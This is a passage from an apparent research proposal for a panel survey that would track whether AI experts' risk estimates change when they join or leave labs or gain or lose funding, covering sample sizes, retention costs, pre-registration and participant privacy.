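At each round, participants would report their employer, main funder, approximate shareholdings, any jobs or grants they had applied for, and any plans to resign. The applications and plans would help to show whether views change in anticipation of a move or new funding, and the applications would also identify unsuccessful applicants for the comparison group.

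The study would need about 50 movers and 150 stayers for each type of event to detect an effect of 0.46. If 3% of the panel joined a lab each year, a panel of 1,000 would produce 90 joiners in three years, and 54 would remain if 40% dropped out. The study would need similar numbers for leaving a lab, gaining a grant and losing a grant. Founding a company is probably too rare to study this way.

Collecting several answers from each person would reduce the number of people needed. If passing moods and rounding accounted for half of the variance in individual changes, averaging four answers before a move and four after it would cut that number by more than a third.

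Keeping people in the study would take money and personal contact. LEAP offers experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, which take a median of 44 minutes each. It still lost 23% of its experts between the first and second waves, though only 4% between the second and third. Paying 1,000 people the same rate per survey for four surveys a year would cost about $670,000 annually. LEAP also awards prizes for accurate forecasts, but no one could award a prize for an accurate forecast of extinction. Starting with an interview, as Gates did, might do more to keep people answering after they change jobs.

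Before the first move, the researchers would publish their predictions, comparison groups, event-study regression and the smallest effect they would consider important. They would do this for both lab money and philanthropic money, ideally with a critic of each helping to write the plan. Zhang and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, later chose a different way of combining forecasts, and reported results from both methods. This is a good model because readers can see whether the change affected the answer.

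Follow-up should last at least two years after a move and include people who leave AI altogether. The panel would also provide private estimates from before an unexpected event, such as the collapse of another large funder like FTX.

### What participants would give up

Participants could not be fully anonymous, because the researchers would need to link each person's answers over time. Participants would have to trust someone with a record of their private fears, their shareholdings and the jobs they had applied for. An employee who defended a lab's safeguards in public but privately called them inadequate would have a lot to lose from a leak, as would a grantee who privately thought the funder exaggerated the danger.

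Removing names offers limited protection. If a data set shows that someone left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join an independent evaluator, many people in the field could guess who it was. The researchers could store names separately from answers, have a different organisation hold the key that links them, and publish only averages for groups of at least ten. They should also tell participants not to disclose confidential test results. A court could still order them to hand over records, which is a realistic worry when the answers concern a listed company.

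The researchers could add random noise to each answer before storing it, so that a leaked record would not reveal exactly what the person said. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds units would usually turn an answer of 20% into one between about 13% and 29%. If *s* was 1 without the noise, the study would need 50% more people to detect the same effect.

Secrecy would also make the results harder to check, since outsiders could not inspect the individual answers. Two teams with different funders could separately analyse the protected data under the same published plan. That would reassure readers who distrust either funder, but participants would have to trust two teams with their answers instead of one.
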